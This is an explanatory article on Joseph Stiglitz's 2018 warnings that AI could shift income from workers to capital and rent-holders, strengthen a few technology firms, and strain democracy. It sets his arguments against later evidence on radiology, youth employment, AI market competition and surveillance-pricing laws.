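# Joseph Stiglitz's 2018 warnings that AI could divide society

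## What Stiglitz said in 2018

Joseph Stiglitz is an American economist at Columbia University. In papers and talks between late 2017 and September 2018, he argued that artificial intelligence (AI) could raise a country's total income and still leave many of its workers worse off, while a few technology companies grew more powerful. He thought the result would depend on what governments did about education, wages, taxes and competition, and that most people could gain with good policy.

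Stiglitz shared the 2001 Nobel prize in economics for work on markets with asymmetric information, where one side of a deal knows more than the other. The Nobel Prize's page *Joseph E. Stiglitz* gives the example of insurance, where a company cannot see which customers are risky but can use their choices to sort them into risk classes. He chaired President Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers from 1995 to 1997 and then served as chief economist of the World Bank until 2000, according to his biography at Columbia University's School of International and Public Affairs. He has also long worked on inequality, including in his 2012 book *The Price of Inequality*.

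Stiglitz's work on information bears directly on what he later said about AI. In 1986 he and Bruce Greenwald showed that when information is imperfect and people cannot insure against every risk, a market left to itself generally misses some Pareto improvements, which are changes that make someone better off and no one worse off. Given that result, there is no general reason to assume that the inventions companies find profitable are also the ones that do society the most good.

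### The paper and slides that came first

Stiglitz developed the argument with Anton Korinek, an economist then at Johns Hopkins University. They showed economists an early version, *Artificial Intelligence, Worker-Replacing Technological Change and Income Distribution* (2017), at a meeting in Toronto that September. The full paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017), followed in December. In it, Korinek and Stiglitz wrote that the main economic challenge from AI would be the distribution of income. They thought economists set themselves "too easy a goal" by saying only that technological progress can make everybody better off, and that economists also had to say how.

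The paper uses a test from the economist John Hicks, which is whether an invention raises or lowers the demand for labour at a given wage. Worker-replacing AI lowers it by doing workers' tasks. Worker-assisting AI, which Stiglitz calls IA, for intelligence-assisting, makes workers more productive. Korinek and Stiglitz expected AI to help in at least some jobs, such as those that apply AI to problems, but thought that overall it was more likely to substitute for human labour. In some of their models, they assumed a machine that replaces workers outright.

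Inequality can grow because innovators earn more than their inventions cost them. Economists call the excess a rent, meaning income above what is needed to get people to supply the work, capital or innovation. Inventions can also increase inequality by changing what employers will pay for different kinds of work and what owners of capital can earn.

Stiglitz also applied his older interest in insurance to new technology. If people could insure themselves against an invention before they knew whether they would be workers or innovators, the winners would owe the losers compensation, and everyone would welcome the invention. Nobody sells such insurance, partly because it is hard to write a contract about something that does not exist yet. The likely winners, such as entrepreneurs, would be the natural insurers, but they almost certainly know more than workers do about what is coming. An innovator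 who had signed away all the gains would also have little reason to innovate.

Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that a government that compensates workers is doing roughly what the missing market would have done, and they reject the complaint that it is interfering with an efficient market. A sceptic could answer that no one signed this imaginary contract, and that judging a policy as if people did not yet know their place in life is already a moral choice. Korinek and Stiglitz also leave the politics aside, calling it an important and perhaps even harder question that is beyond their scope.

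In April 2018 Stiglitz presented the joint work at an event of the Institute for New Economic Thinking and the International Monetary Fund. His slides, *The Macroeconomics of AI* (2018), described a "big concern" that robots that replace labour might cause so much inequality and unemployment that society would be worse off, even if a few individuals gained. He also presented the alternative view that the same machines would make a large part of the population more productive. He wrote that most individuals could lose without government intervention, but that with it everyone could normally be better off.

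He also rejected a popular remedy, universal basic income (UBI), which is a regular cash payment to everyone without conditions. One slide is headed "UBI not solution". He argued that jobs give people meaning and status as well as money, though he allowed that this might be true only of the current generation. He also discussed politics, which the paper had set aside, and wrote that "Politics matters". It was economically feasible for everyone to share the gains, he said, but the economy might not go that way.

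The Guardian published an interview with Stiglitz about AI on 8 September 2018.

### The Royal Society lecture

Three days later Stiglitz spoke in London at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. His lecture was the fifth event in a free public series. The Royal Society's event page, *You and AI* (2018), announced a talk on how AI might affect working life and how society might share the benefits. DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, supported the event, according to a description of the recording, Stiglitz's *You and AI*.

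On the same day, the Royal Society and the British Academy released a review of more than 160 papers on AI and work. The Royal Society's announcement, *The impact of AI on work* (2018), reported an emerging consensus that 10 to 30 per cent of UK jobs were automatable. It also cautioned that eye-catching figures on job losses could mislead and that researchers had made little progress in making them more precise.

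The slides for Stiglitz's lecture, *You and AI*, begin by noting that machines have long been stronger than people and that computers process and store information better. AI, he wrote, is about machines that "can learn faster than humans". This sounds bolder than his April slides, where he called AI "just a change in technology", if perhaps a dramatic one. He seems to have held both views. *AI heralds a 'new era of prosperity', predicts Joseph Stiglitz* (Sittamparam, 2018), an article in the wealth magazine Spear's, quotes him describing AI as a continuation of the past 250 years in some ways and different in others.

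Stiglitz also said that machines would be able to replace humans in many areas, even quite complicated ones. But he added that what they can do depends on the data people give them, and that they had struggled with some work that seems to need only modest skills. He said "only 30 to 40%" of jobs were under threat in what he called the intermediate future. The slide gives no source for that range, whose lower end is the upper end of the range in the academies' review.

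Stiglitz also distinguished AI that replaces workers from IA, which assists them. He said AI in this sense was likely to reduce the demand for labour, especially unskilled labour, while IA was likely to increase it. The balance would depend partly on how far a country raised its workers' skills. He drew the distinction less sharply in conversation with the audience. Sittamparam reports his example of software that reads medical scans better than people do. Stiglitz said this was bad news for radiologists, except that reading scans is only part of their job and they would be free to do other things. So a machine can replace a person at one task and assist the same person overall. Stiglitz's April slides describe a case that fits the distinction less easily, in which a technology makes each worker more productive but employment falls because firms cannot easily use the extra labour power without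 more capital.

Stiglitz said in the lecture that the national pie would be larger in either case. Sittamparam reported this as "a bigger share of the pie", which is a different claim, because a country's income can grow while most people's share of it shrinks. Stiglitz turned to that possibility next, showing two pairs of charts, each with a "Current" and a "Future" division of national income. In one pair, the labour share, the part that goes to workers, falls from 62 to 50 per cent. He gave no date for "Future" and no source for the charts, so they work better as an illustration than as a forecast.

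Stiglitz said that who would get the larger income "depends on government policies." He said the right policies could bring full employment and let workers share in the growth, while the wrong ones could raise unemployment and leave workers worse off.

He offered historical evidence. One chart compared American productivity from 1948 to 2017 with a typical worker's hourly pay and showed a widening gap between them. Others showed a similar gap in Europe, and inequality rising less in some European countries than in others. The European comparison is the most important evidence, because these countries had access to much the same technology but ended up with different distributions of income. It doesn't prove that policy caused the difference, since the countries differ in other ways too.

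Stiglitz then wrote that the matter was "more than just redistribution – though that's important". Redistribution changes incomes through taxes and transfers after the market has set them, while predistribution changes the incomes the market sets, through rules such as labour and competition law. He did not use the word "predistribution" on the slides, but one heading was "Basic rules of the game". It followed a chart of maximum university tuition fees across the United Kingdom, which showed £9,250 a year in England and £4,030 in Northern Ireland. After slides on raising demand for unskilled labour and keeping the economy at full employment, he concluded that with the right policies, AI could bring "shared prosperity, with meaningful work for all those who desire it".

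Diane Coyle, an economist and professor of public policy at Cambridge, was the respondent. She was scheduled to give her own thoughts before joining Stiglitz for questions. Spear's and Times Higher Education both covered the evening, but neither reported her remarks.

### One lecture, two eras

The two magazines used very different phrases. Spear's ran its report on 13 September under a headline in which AI "heralds" a new era of prosperity and Stiglitz "predicts" it. Times Higher Education published its report, *Joseph Stiglitz* (2018), a day later, with a headline about education and a line beneath it warning of a "new era of fascism".

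Stiglitz used both phrases, but he put a condition before each. He told the audience that if we don't manage the rise of AI well, "it could well be a new era of fascism". His sentence about shared prosperity starts "With the right policies in place", and Sittamparam's report ends with the opposite case, that without the right policy "the kind of dystopia for us will only get worse". Times Higher Education included the condition in the line under its headline. The Spear's headline omitted it, along with the word "shared", which was the point of the sentence.

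Times Higher Education misreported the academies' estimate of the share of UK jobs that could be automated as 30 to 40 per cent. The academies had announced 10 to 30 per cent. Stiglitz's slide gave the higher range, so the reporter may have mixed up the two.

### The address in Washington, and the argument as a whole

On 21 September Stiglitz gave the opening address at a hearing of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces competition and consumer protection law. He spoke about market power, a firm's ability to set prices or wages without losing its customers or workers to rivals. According to the FTC's transcript, *Competition and Consumer Protection in the 21st Century* (2018), he said that large collections of data could keep new competitors out and had made price discrimination pervasive. Price discrimination means charging buyers different prices for the same thing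 according to what each will pay. He did not mention AI, but in the lecture he had said that the abilities of learning machines depend on data.

His argument about AI comes down to three claims:

- AI can shift income away from workers, towards the owners of capital and the people who collect rents.
- AI can add to the power of a few firms.
- Government policy decides how far either of these happens.

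In 2018, Stiglitz's claim about workers had more support than his claim about firms. A formal paper backed the claim about workers with models of what happens to wages when machines do the work. The claim about firms had less support where it concerned AI. The lecture slides show rents taking a growing share of income but don't mention any companies. Sittamparam reports a spoken warning about monopolies among the owners of AI technology, with Alphabet and Microsoft as examples. The fuller case is in an address about the economy in general.

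The claim about policy is the hardest to pin down because Stiglitz meant two things by it. He meant that governments have tools that would work, which he and Korinek tried to show with economics, and that governments might actually use them. His own remarks cast doubt on the second point, despite the lecture's hopeful ending. "Those at the top shape the rules of the game", he told the London audience. If AI makes the people at the top richer, it also gives them more means to resist the policies he was counting on.

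## How AI could shift income away from workers

Stiglitz's claim about workers depends on the difference between AI that replaces them and AI that assists them. The two are hard to tell apart, because the same software can replace workers in one market and assist them in another, depending on how much more customers buy when prices fall. Suppose software lets every worker at a firm produce twice as much. The firm now needs half as many workers to make the same amount. But its costs have fallen too, and if it cuts its prices and customers buy three times as much, it will need more workers than before.

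### Radiology as a test case

Stiglitz ran into this difficulty with his own example, scan-reading software. In London he presented it as AI that assists, but nine months earlier he and Korinek had listed many uses of radiology among the areas where AI had recently overtaken people, and had written that AI might lower radiologists' wages. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, had gone much further in 2016, saying that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do the work better within five years, or ten at most.

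The ten years have passed, and the United States has more radiologists than it had at the start. AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*, a report on a radiology news site, cites a Yale team's count of 34,328 practising radiologists in 2010 and 38,306 in 2022, a rise of 12 per cent, though the population grew almost as fast. Pay has also risen. In July 2026 Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reported that average pay had reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9 per cent in a year. Employers had 7,469 openings in May 2026, about a fifth of which had been open for more than 60 days.

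Part of the explanation, as Stiglitz said, is that radiologists do more than read scans. In *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent only 36 per cent of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on things like supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. So even software that did all the reading would free up about a third of their time, if doctors ordered the same number of scans.

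But doctors would probably order more scans. When hospitals switched from film to digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists got much faster. At Vancouver General Hospital, their productivity rose by 27 per cent for plain X-rays and 98 per cent for CT scans within a year. Mousa writes that no radiologists lost their jobs. Doctors got results sooner and ordered more scans, and the number per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60 per cent between 2000 and 2008.

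The law also protects radiologists. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, and many malpractice insurers won't cover a diagnosis that software makes alone. Insurers have some reason for caution, because a program's accuracy can drop by up to 20 percentage points on scans from an unfamiliar hospital. Some hospital managers still think the rules are the obstacle to replacing radiologists with AI. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, a commentary that disagrees with them, quotes Mitchell Katz, the head of New York City's public hospitals: "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment."

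If Katz is right, a change in payment rules could suddenly turn software that assists radiologists into software that replaces them, even if the software itself stayed the same. Radiology has so far turned out as Stiglitz described it in London, and his earlier worry about wages has not come true. But an ageing population was going to need more scans anyway, and most workers have no rule that reserves the last step of their job for them. Radiology is therefore a poor guide to what will happen to workers such as customer service staff.

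### How many jobs were under threat

Stiglitz told his Royal Society audience that "only" 30 to 40 per cent of jobs were under threat, which suggests that he meant to reassure them. His figure was still higher than the academies' figure of 10 to 30 per cent for the UK.

The review, the Royal Society and British Academy's *The impact of artificial intelligence on work*, explains where the estimates came from. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne assessed 702 American occupations and put 47 per cent of US employment at high risk. Critics objected that a machine might do only some of the tasks in a job, and researchers who looked at tasks got lower numbers. A 2016 study for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, found that 10 per cent of UK jobs were automatable, while the accounting firm PwC put 30 per cent at high risk in 2018. The academies cite these two studies for their "consensus"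 range, although the higher estimate is three times the lower.

Stiglitz's figure is consistent with some of this research. Another OECD study found that 12 per cent of UK jobs had more than a 70 per cent risk of automation and a further 25 per cent had a risk between 50 and 70 per cent. The total, 37 per cent, falls within his range. He may have used a lower threshold for "threat" than the academies used for "highly automatable", but he doesn't define "threat" on his slide.

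These numbers are not forecasts of unemployment. The academies warned that the estimates depend on a few surveys of opinion about what machines will be able to do, and that many of the affected jobs will change without disappearing. They also cited a PwC forecast that AI would displace about a fifth of UK jobs over 20 years and create roughly as many new ones.

A count of threatened jobs also leaves out the effect on people who keep their jobs. Machines can lower their pay by competing with them, which matters a great deal for Stiglitz's argument.

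### A model in which machines do the same work

Korinek and Stiglitz show this with a very simple model:

Y = F(K, H + M)

Y is the economy's output, K is capital such as buildings and ordinary equipment, H is human labour and M is machine labour. The plus sign represents the important assumption that human and machine labour are perfect substitutes, so a firm doesn't care which it uses. The model also has constant returns to scale, so doubling all the inputs doubles output, and competition ensures that each unit of an input earns what the last unit adds to output.

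For example, if output is Y = √(K(H + M)), where K is capital, H is human labour and M is machine labour, an economy with 100 units of capital, 100 units of human labour and no machine labour produces 100. Half of all income goes to capital and half to labour, so workers and owners of capital get 50 each. The table shows what happens when 44 units of machine labour are added, first with the same amount of capital and then after capital has grown in proportion to labour.

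| | No machines | 44 machines, same capital | 44 machines, more capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital (K) | 100 | 100 | 144 |
| Total output | 100 | 120 | 144 |
| Income of human workers | 50 | 41.7 | 50 |
| Income of owners of capital | 50 | 60 | 72 |
| Income of owners of machines | 0 | 18.3 | 22 |
| Human workers' share of income | 50% | 35% | 35% |

In the middle column, the economy is 20 per cent richer but human workers are 17 per cent poorer, even though they are no worse at their jobs. Their wage falls because 144 units of labour now share the capital that 100 used to share, so an extra hour of work adds less to output. Owners of capital earn more because capital is now scarcer relative to labour.

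Korinek and Stiglitz prove that part of this is a pure transfer. With constant returns, the payments to labour and capital add up to total output:

(H + M)F_L + K·F_K = Y

F_L is the wage and F_K is what a unit of capital earns. One more small unit of machine labour adds F_L to output, and F_L is also exactly what that unit gets paid. Nothing is left over for anyone else, so the changes in all the other incomes must cancel out:

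(H + M)F_LL + K·F_KL = 0

Here (H + M)F_LL is the pay that existing labour loses and K·F_KL is the extra income that capital gains. In the example, capital gains 10, of which 8.3 comes from human workers and 1.7 from the owners of the machines, because each new machine also competes with the machines already at work. The owners of capital did nothing to earn the 10, which matters for whether a government could compensate workers.

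The long-run outcome depends on whether everything else can grow too. Higher returns should encourage people to invest in more capital, and if capital keeps pace with labour, as in the last column, the wage returns to where it started. But the workers' share of income still heads towards zero as machines multiply, even though no worker's pay has fallen. Korinek and Stiglitz think this "would not be too bad for workers" if they care only about their absolute income and not about how they compare with others.

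Catching up can take a long time, though. They cite research in which capital takes decades to adjust to a major labour-saving technology. The academies' review describes a similar delay during the British Industrial Revolution, when output per worker rose but the purchasing power of wages stagnated, which historians call "Engels' pause". Wages began to grow in line with productivity only in the mid-nineteenth century, after a long build-up of capital.

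The outlook for workers is worse if production needs something that nobody can make more of. Stiglitz's April slides give land and energy as examples. Suppose K in the formula is land, fixed at 100, and machine labour grows to 300. Output doubles to 200 and landowners' income doubles to 100, but human workers' income halves from 50 to 25. Scarce land can also raise workers' rents. Korinek and Stiglitz add that even if wages don't fall, richer people may outbid workers for homes near the city centre, leaving workers with longer commutes.

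The model's weakest assumption is that machine labour simply adds to human labour, so one can replace the other. Scan-reading software can replace perhaps a third of a radiologist's work, but it makes the rest more valuable if doctors order more scans. The model also leaves out new kinds of work. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, whose work the academies review, argue that automation creates new tasks for people and lowers prices, which raises demand for labour elsewhere. Korinek and Stiglitz add that as labour's share of costs shrinks, inventors have less to gain from saving labour and more to gain from saving capital, which could slow the shift of income away from workers.

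Stiglitz doubted that this brake was strong enough. He argued in the April slides that many employers pay more than they have to, because workers who feel well treated, or who fear losing a good job, work harder. Economists call this an efficiency wage. If employers are reluctant to cut pay, a machine that lowers the value of labour will cause unemployment instead of lower wages. Each firm also ignores how its own inventions affect unemployment across the economy, so under some conditions firms will develop too much labour-saving technology.

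### A smaller share of a larger pie

In the model, workers can lose while the economy grows, but it can't be used to estimate how large the loss would be. Stiglitz's only figures for the size of the loss were in the "Current" and "Future" charts from his lecture. The charts are illustrations, but one can still work out what their numbers would mean.

In the charts, the bottom 90 per cent's share of national income falls from 53 to 45 per cent, and the top 1 per cent's share rises by the same amount, from 20 to 28 per cent. The share of the 9 per cent in between stays at 27 per cent.

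The share of income going to the bottom 90 per cent falls from 53 to 45 per cent, so total income would have to grow by about 18 per cent for them to have as much as before. Labour's share falls from 62 to 50 per cent, so keeping labour income the same would require growth of 24 per cent. With a constant population and growth of 2 per cent a year, that would take about eight years for the bottom 90 per cent and eleven for labour. Most people would therefore end up better off than they started if the shift took 30 years, but not if it took five. By the time the bottom 90 per cent had as much income as before, the income of the top 1 per cent would have risen by about 65 per cent.

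In the machine model, human workers lose income to the owners of capital and machines. In the charts, however, capital's share slips from 21 to 20 per cent, while the share going to rents grows from 17 to 30 per cent. Stiglitz's picture of the future therefore depends not only on machines competing with workers but also on firms being able to charge more than their costs, which connects it to his argument about the power of technology companies.

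### What payroll records show

The best known study of AI and employment is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They used records from ADP, a large American payroll company, covering millions of workers up to June 2026, and compared occupations exposed to AI, where it can do many of the tasks, with less exposed ones. They found no evidence of widespread job losses across the economy. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the exposed occupations was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment in the less exposed ones. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

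The 19 per cent is relative to employment in less exposed occupations and doesn't mean that a fifth of these young people lost their jobs. If employment in the less exposed occupations grew by 10 per cent, for example, a fall of 11 per cent in the exposed ones would produce that figure.

An earlier version, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), found that the declines in young Americans' employment were concentrated in occupations where AI automates work rather than helping people do it, as Stiglitz's distinction would suggest. It also found that employers had adjusted mainly by employing fewer people and much less by changing pay. This looks more like the unemployment Stiglitz expected when employers don't cut wages than like the machine model, in which everyone keeps working and wages fall.

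Stiglitz was less accurate about who would be affected. He expected AI to reduce demand for unskilled labour in particular, and the academies cited a PwC estimate that 46 per cent of British workers with few qualifications were at risk, against 12 per cent of graduates. But the gap in the ADP data is between younger and older workers. He came closer when he told Times Higher Education that people who could handle only routine work were "becoming obsolete", since beginners often get the routine work. In the commentary *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, Jones and O'Donnell (2026) worry that AI "may be eliminating the way in" even in radiology, but they give no figures, and the number of places for trainee radiologists in the US rose by a third between 2010 and 2025.

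Fortune (2026) reported that economists at Google blamed the gap on interest rates rather than AI, since rates could have made firms stop hiring beginners at about the time ChatGPT came out. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors had tried to account for this by controlling for shocks that hit a whole firm, and their result also held when they left out technology companies. These checks weaken the objection but don't remove it, because a firm that is short of money may cut its junior office jobs first. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the US and the UK. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) concluded that studies could not yet determine AI's overall effect on employment, because too little time had passed and firms were still making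 only modest use of AI.

Even perfect employment data could not show whether income is moving away from workers. In the machine model, human employment stays at 100 after the machines arrive, but workers' share of income falls from 50 to 35 per cent. Conversely, if firms hired fewer beginners and paid experienced staff more, young people would suffer but labour's share could stay the same.

Figures for labour's share of income would be more direct, but they can also mislead, because they count both a radiologist's $571,000 and a cleaner's wage as labour income. Labour's share could hold steady while the bottom 90 per cent fell behind. If labour's share fell, economists would still have to separate the effect of AI from other causes.

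Writing for the Banque de France, Genre and Parpais report on the bank's early 2026 survey of about 7,000 firms in France. Two thirds of those with 20 or more employees already used generative AI. Over the next three years, the firms expected larger gains in productivity and slightly lower employment, but no significant fall in their prices. These are only expectations, but if firms do produce more with fewer people and don't pass the savings on to customers, the gains will have to go to their remaining workers, their owners or the companies that sell them the AI.

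## The power of technology firms and the risk to democracy

A company that sells AI can keep a large part of the gains only if rivals can't undercut it. Stiglitz's second claim is that rivals often can't, and that such companies also use their profits to influence the laws that might have restrained them.

### How a company keeps its lead

Any number of people can use the same software at once. Society would gain most if inventions were free to everyone, but then inventors would struggle to earn a living from them. Patents, copyright and trade secrets let inventors exclude others and charge for access, which can earn them rents. Korinek and Stiglitz wrote that if many people were equally good at innovating, competition would reduce their expected rents to zero, though a lucky few would still get very rich.

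Rents can last even without a patent. Suppose a company has spent $1 billion on a program that costs almost nothing to supply to one more customer. If a rival spent another $1 billion on an equally good program, the first company would cut its price to almost nothing rather than lose its customers, because it couldn't get its billion back by giving up. The rival would then never recover its costs. A rival that foresees this stays away, so the first company can keep its price high.

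Korinek, Schindler and Stiglitz (2022), in *Technological Progress and Artificial Intelligence*, applied this reasoning to AI. They added that AI products often have network effects, meaning each user gains when more people join. This is partly because a company with more users collects more data, trains better algorithms and attracts still more users. Even a competitor that stole the leader's algorithm might fall behind again, because the leader would keep improving its own. Korinek and colleagues allowed that future methods may need less data.

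### The address to the Federal Trade Commission

Stiglitz's address to the FTC in September 2018 covered the American economy as a whole. He recalled that his colleagues in the Clinton administration had broadly agreed in 1995 that America had a monopoly problem, and said that it had become much worse. According to the FTC transcript, his examples included banks, hospitals, drugstores and the makers of dog food, batteries and coffins. He said that customers often don't notice how little choice they have because businesses with different names belong to the same owner.

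He gave several causes. People were spending more on local services, which often face little competition, and technology had brought network effects, large upfront costs and big data. He also blamed companies for inventing new ways to protect themselves, such as restrictive contracts and buying rivals early. He joked that his own business school taught students how to be anticompetitive. In his slides, included in the FTC's *Hearing #2 on Competition and Consumer Protection in the 21st Century* (2018), he argued that upfront costs were not the main cause, because investment should then have risen as a share of the economy, but it had fallen.

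Stiglitz argued that rents, which he defined as the income left after paying workers and a normal return on capital, had grown. Part of his evidence was that workers' share of national income was falling and, by his measure, so was the share needed for a normal return on capital, so the remainder must have grown. He attributed some of it to land and a lot of it to market power.

The weak point in this calculation of rents is the normal return on capital, which economists have to estimate. Suppose a country's capital is worth three times its yearly income. If investors need a return of 7 per cent to make the risk worthwhile, capital's normal share is 21 per cent of income. If they need 10 per cent, it is 30 per cent, and estimated rents are nine percentage points lower for the same economy. Stiglitz also cited growing gaps between prices and costs in many industries, evidence that doesn't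 depend on this calculation.

Stiglitz was more cautious about data on his slides than in his speech. In the speech he said data could be "a very big entry barrier", but on the slides he wrote only that there "may be returns to scale in data". He also wrote that data sometimes had social value but often just helped companies get more money out of buyers, and that there was little evidence on the balance between the two.

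### Competition in AI by 2026

Eight years after Stiglitz's London lecture, neither of the companies he named there, Alphabet and Microsoft, has a monopoly in AI. The strongest models on public sale in late 2026 come from three American companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Alphabet's subsidiary Google. Anthropic did not exist when Stiglitz spoke. Other companies offer open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the best of these, mostly Chinese, are only some months behind.

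This is hard to reconcile with the argument that potential rivals stay away. One reason is that even a very expensive model is soon out of date, so a newcomer can skip the current generation of models and compete in the next. Each answer from a large model also uses costly computing, so a company can't threaten to cut its price to almost nothing as easily as a seller of ordinary software can. Private user data has also so far mattered less than Stiglitz expected, because developers trained their models largely on public internet text, which their rivals could collect too.

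His argument applies better to the businesses that supply AI developers. Training a leading model takes so much computing that few companies can afford it, and open-weight models don't remove this obstacle, since somebody still has to pay to train the next one. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing from the big cloud companies. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Alphabet and Amazon have both invested heavily in Anthropic. These stakes don't give the investors control, but they mean there is less competition than the number of company names suggests, much as with Stiglitz's drugstores.

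Stiglitz told the FTC that signs of market power include large mark-ups and profits that persist for years without attracting new competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic don't fit, since both have lost money for most of their history and new competitors have kept arriving. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI, comes closer. In its 2025 financial year it kept about 75 cents of every dollar of sales after the direct cost of making its products, although it had to pay for its research out of that.

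Heavy spending on AI also contrasts with the weak investment that Stiglitz blamed on market power in 2018. It could still end in monopoly, because investors may be funding today's losses in the hope of collecting rents once weaker rivals give up. Open-weight models would limit those rents more for some customers than for others. A shop that uses software to answer routine emails may be happy with a model that is six months old, while a drug company searching for new medicines may pay a very high price for the best one.

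### One price or many

A company with market power can also charge some customers more than others. Suppose a shop buys headphones for $20 a pair and has three customers. Anna would pay up to $90, Ben up to $60 and Cara up to $30. If the shop has to charge everyone the same price, it makes the most profit at $60, selling two pairs for a profit of $80. Anna pays $30 less than the headphones are worth to her. Cara goes without, although she would have paid more than a pair costs the shop.

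| | One price | Exact personal prices | Discount for Cara only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna pays | $60 | $90 | $60 |
| Ben pays | $60 | $60 | $60 |
| Cara pays | no sale | $30 | $25 |
| Shop's profit | $80 | $120 | $85 |
| Buyers' gain | $30 | $0 | $35 |
| Total gain | $110 | $120 | $120 |

If the shop knows exactly what each person would pay, it can charge each of them that amount. Cara now gets her headphones, so the total gain rises, but the shop takes all of it. Stiglitz acknowledged at the FTC that price discrimination makes the economy less efficient except when it is perfect, as it is here. He said the only harm then is that money moves from buyers to the seller.

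Real sellers have to guess what each customer will pay. Suppose the shop asks Ben for $70 half the time, and he walks away whenever it does. Its average profit falls from $120 to $100. That is still more than the $80 it made with one price, so the shop will stick with personal prices. But the total gain is now $100, less than the $110 when everybody paid the same.

The last column shows the usual defence of personal prices, that they let sellers serve poorer buyers. Cara and the shop both gain and nobody loses, so this is a Pareto improvement. Student discounts can work this way. But a shop that knows enough to offer Cara a discount may also be able to charge Anna more.

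A customer willing to pay $90 for an item may not be rich, but may have nowhere else to buy it. In an interview with Andy Fitch around the end of 2019, Stiglitz described an online seller of office supplies that knows how far each customer lives from the nearest shop. He said that sellers face the least competition in poor neighbourhoods and can charge the highest prices there.

Competition would protect Anna. If a second shop had the same information, it could offer her the headphones for $85, the first shop could then offer $80, and so on until she paid little more than $20. Personalized prices therefore do the most harm where customers have few alternatives.

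### What sellers do with personal data

When Stiglitz spoke with Fitch, he was still talking about sellers with a lot of data. By about early 2021, he was saying that companies used AI to judge how much each customer wanted something and set prices accordingly. In that conversation with Korinek, GovAI's *Joseph Stiglitz & Anton Korinek on AI and Inequality*, he called this discrimination "very invidious" and said it had a racial and gender component.

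There is some evidence that companies do this, but not much of it is public. *FTC proposal would require retailers to be transparent about personalized pricing* (Durbin, 2026) describes preliminary findings that the FTC published in January 2025. Grocers, clothing companies and others were using outside firms to help tailor online prices to shoppers' locations, browsing histories and how long they left items in their virtual carts. The FTC also gave a hypothetical example of a new parent who sees more expensive baby thermometers on the first page of search results. This differs slightly from price discrimination, because the parent could still scroll down and find a cheaper thermometer at the price everyone else sees.

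Smalley (2026), in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, gives more concrete cases. A reporter in San Francisco changed a web browser's location and found that people in Phoenix and the Midwest could book the same New York hotel rooms for less. A whistleblower from a large ride-hailing company said its app charged people more when their phone batteries were low. The hotel prices might be defensible if they reflected differences in income, but the ride prices would be much harder to defend, since a passenger with a low battery needs a ride urgently but isn't necessarily rich. Smalley notes that the Kroger grocery chain denies accusations that it sets prices this way.

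American lawmakers have acted without waiting for better evidence. In July 2026, New Jersey banned what critics call surveillance pricing, and PYMNTS's *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels* (2026) reports that the state also imposed a one-year moratorium on new electronic shelf labels. Connecticut, Maryland and Seattle also have bans. New York's city council passed one by 44 votes to 5 on 12 November, with fines of up to $1,000 for each violation. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, says the agency can't ban the practice in all circumstances. In August the agency proposed requiring companies to disclose personalised prices and the types of data behind them, and in October it ordered nine companies to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay.

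New York's bill exempts genuine, transparent discounts, including those for students and veterans. The council was trying to protect Cara's discount while banning Anna's surcharge, but the two can be hard to separate. The shop could list the headphones at $90, then offer Ben $30 off and Cara $60 off. Every personal price would look like a discount, but customers would pay the same prices as in the middle column of the table. How well the ban works will therefore depend heavily on how strictly the city judges which discounts are genuine.

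### From market power to political power

Stiglitz told the FTC that concentrated economic power turns into political power and undermines democracy. He regards this as one of the original concerns of competition law. In *Towards a Broader View of Competition Policy*, he writes that American antitrust law began as a political effort to limit the power of the trusts, the large monopolies of the time. He told Fitch that the United States had moved towards "one dollar, one vote", citing big banks that bought deregulation before the financial crisis and a bailout after it.

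He had also told the FTC that concentrated ownership of the media was especially dangerous, because it could reduce competition between ideas. In 2021 he warned Korinek that AI could identify people inclined to gamble and encourage them, or send misinformation about vaccines to those most likely to believe it. He thought political manipulation was particularly serious because politics sets the rules for the whole economy. Asked whether democracy would correct high inequality by itself, he said he saw a force working against this, and put the chance that America would turn back at "just over 50%".

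The new pricing laws are a small piece of evidence against this pessimism. Retailers and technology companies have a lot of money at stake, and New York City's council still voted against their interests by nearly nine to one. But the state legislature passed a similar bill in June, and the governor had not signed it by mid-November.

### The warning of a "new era of fascism"

Stiglitz's warning about fascism is mainly about voters who have lost out, unlike his argument about money, which concerns the people who have gained. In London he pointed to the supporters of "the person in the White House now", Donald Trump. He said the links between support for Trump and unemployment, low wages and deindustrialisation were "very clear and fairly unambiguous", according to Times Higher Education. He compared the danger to that of the 1930s.

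Studies comparing places support him. In *Political Machinery* (2018), Carl Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen found that Trump did better in 2016 in areas more exposed to industrial robots, even after they accounted for trade and other explanations. They estimated that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton if exposure to robots had not increased in the years before the election. But Trump won each state by less than one percentage point, so many other small influences could also have decided the result.

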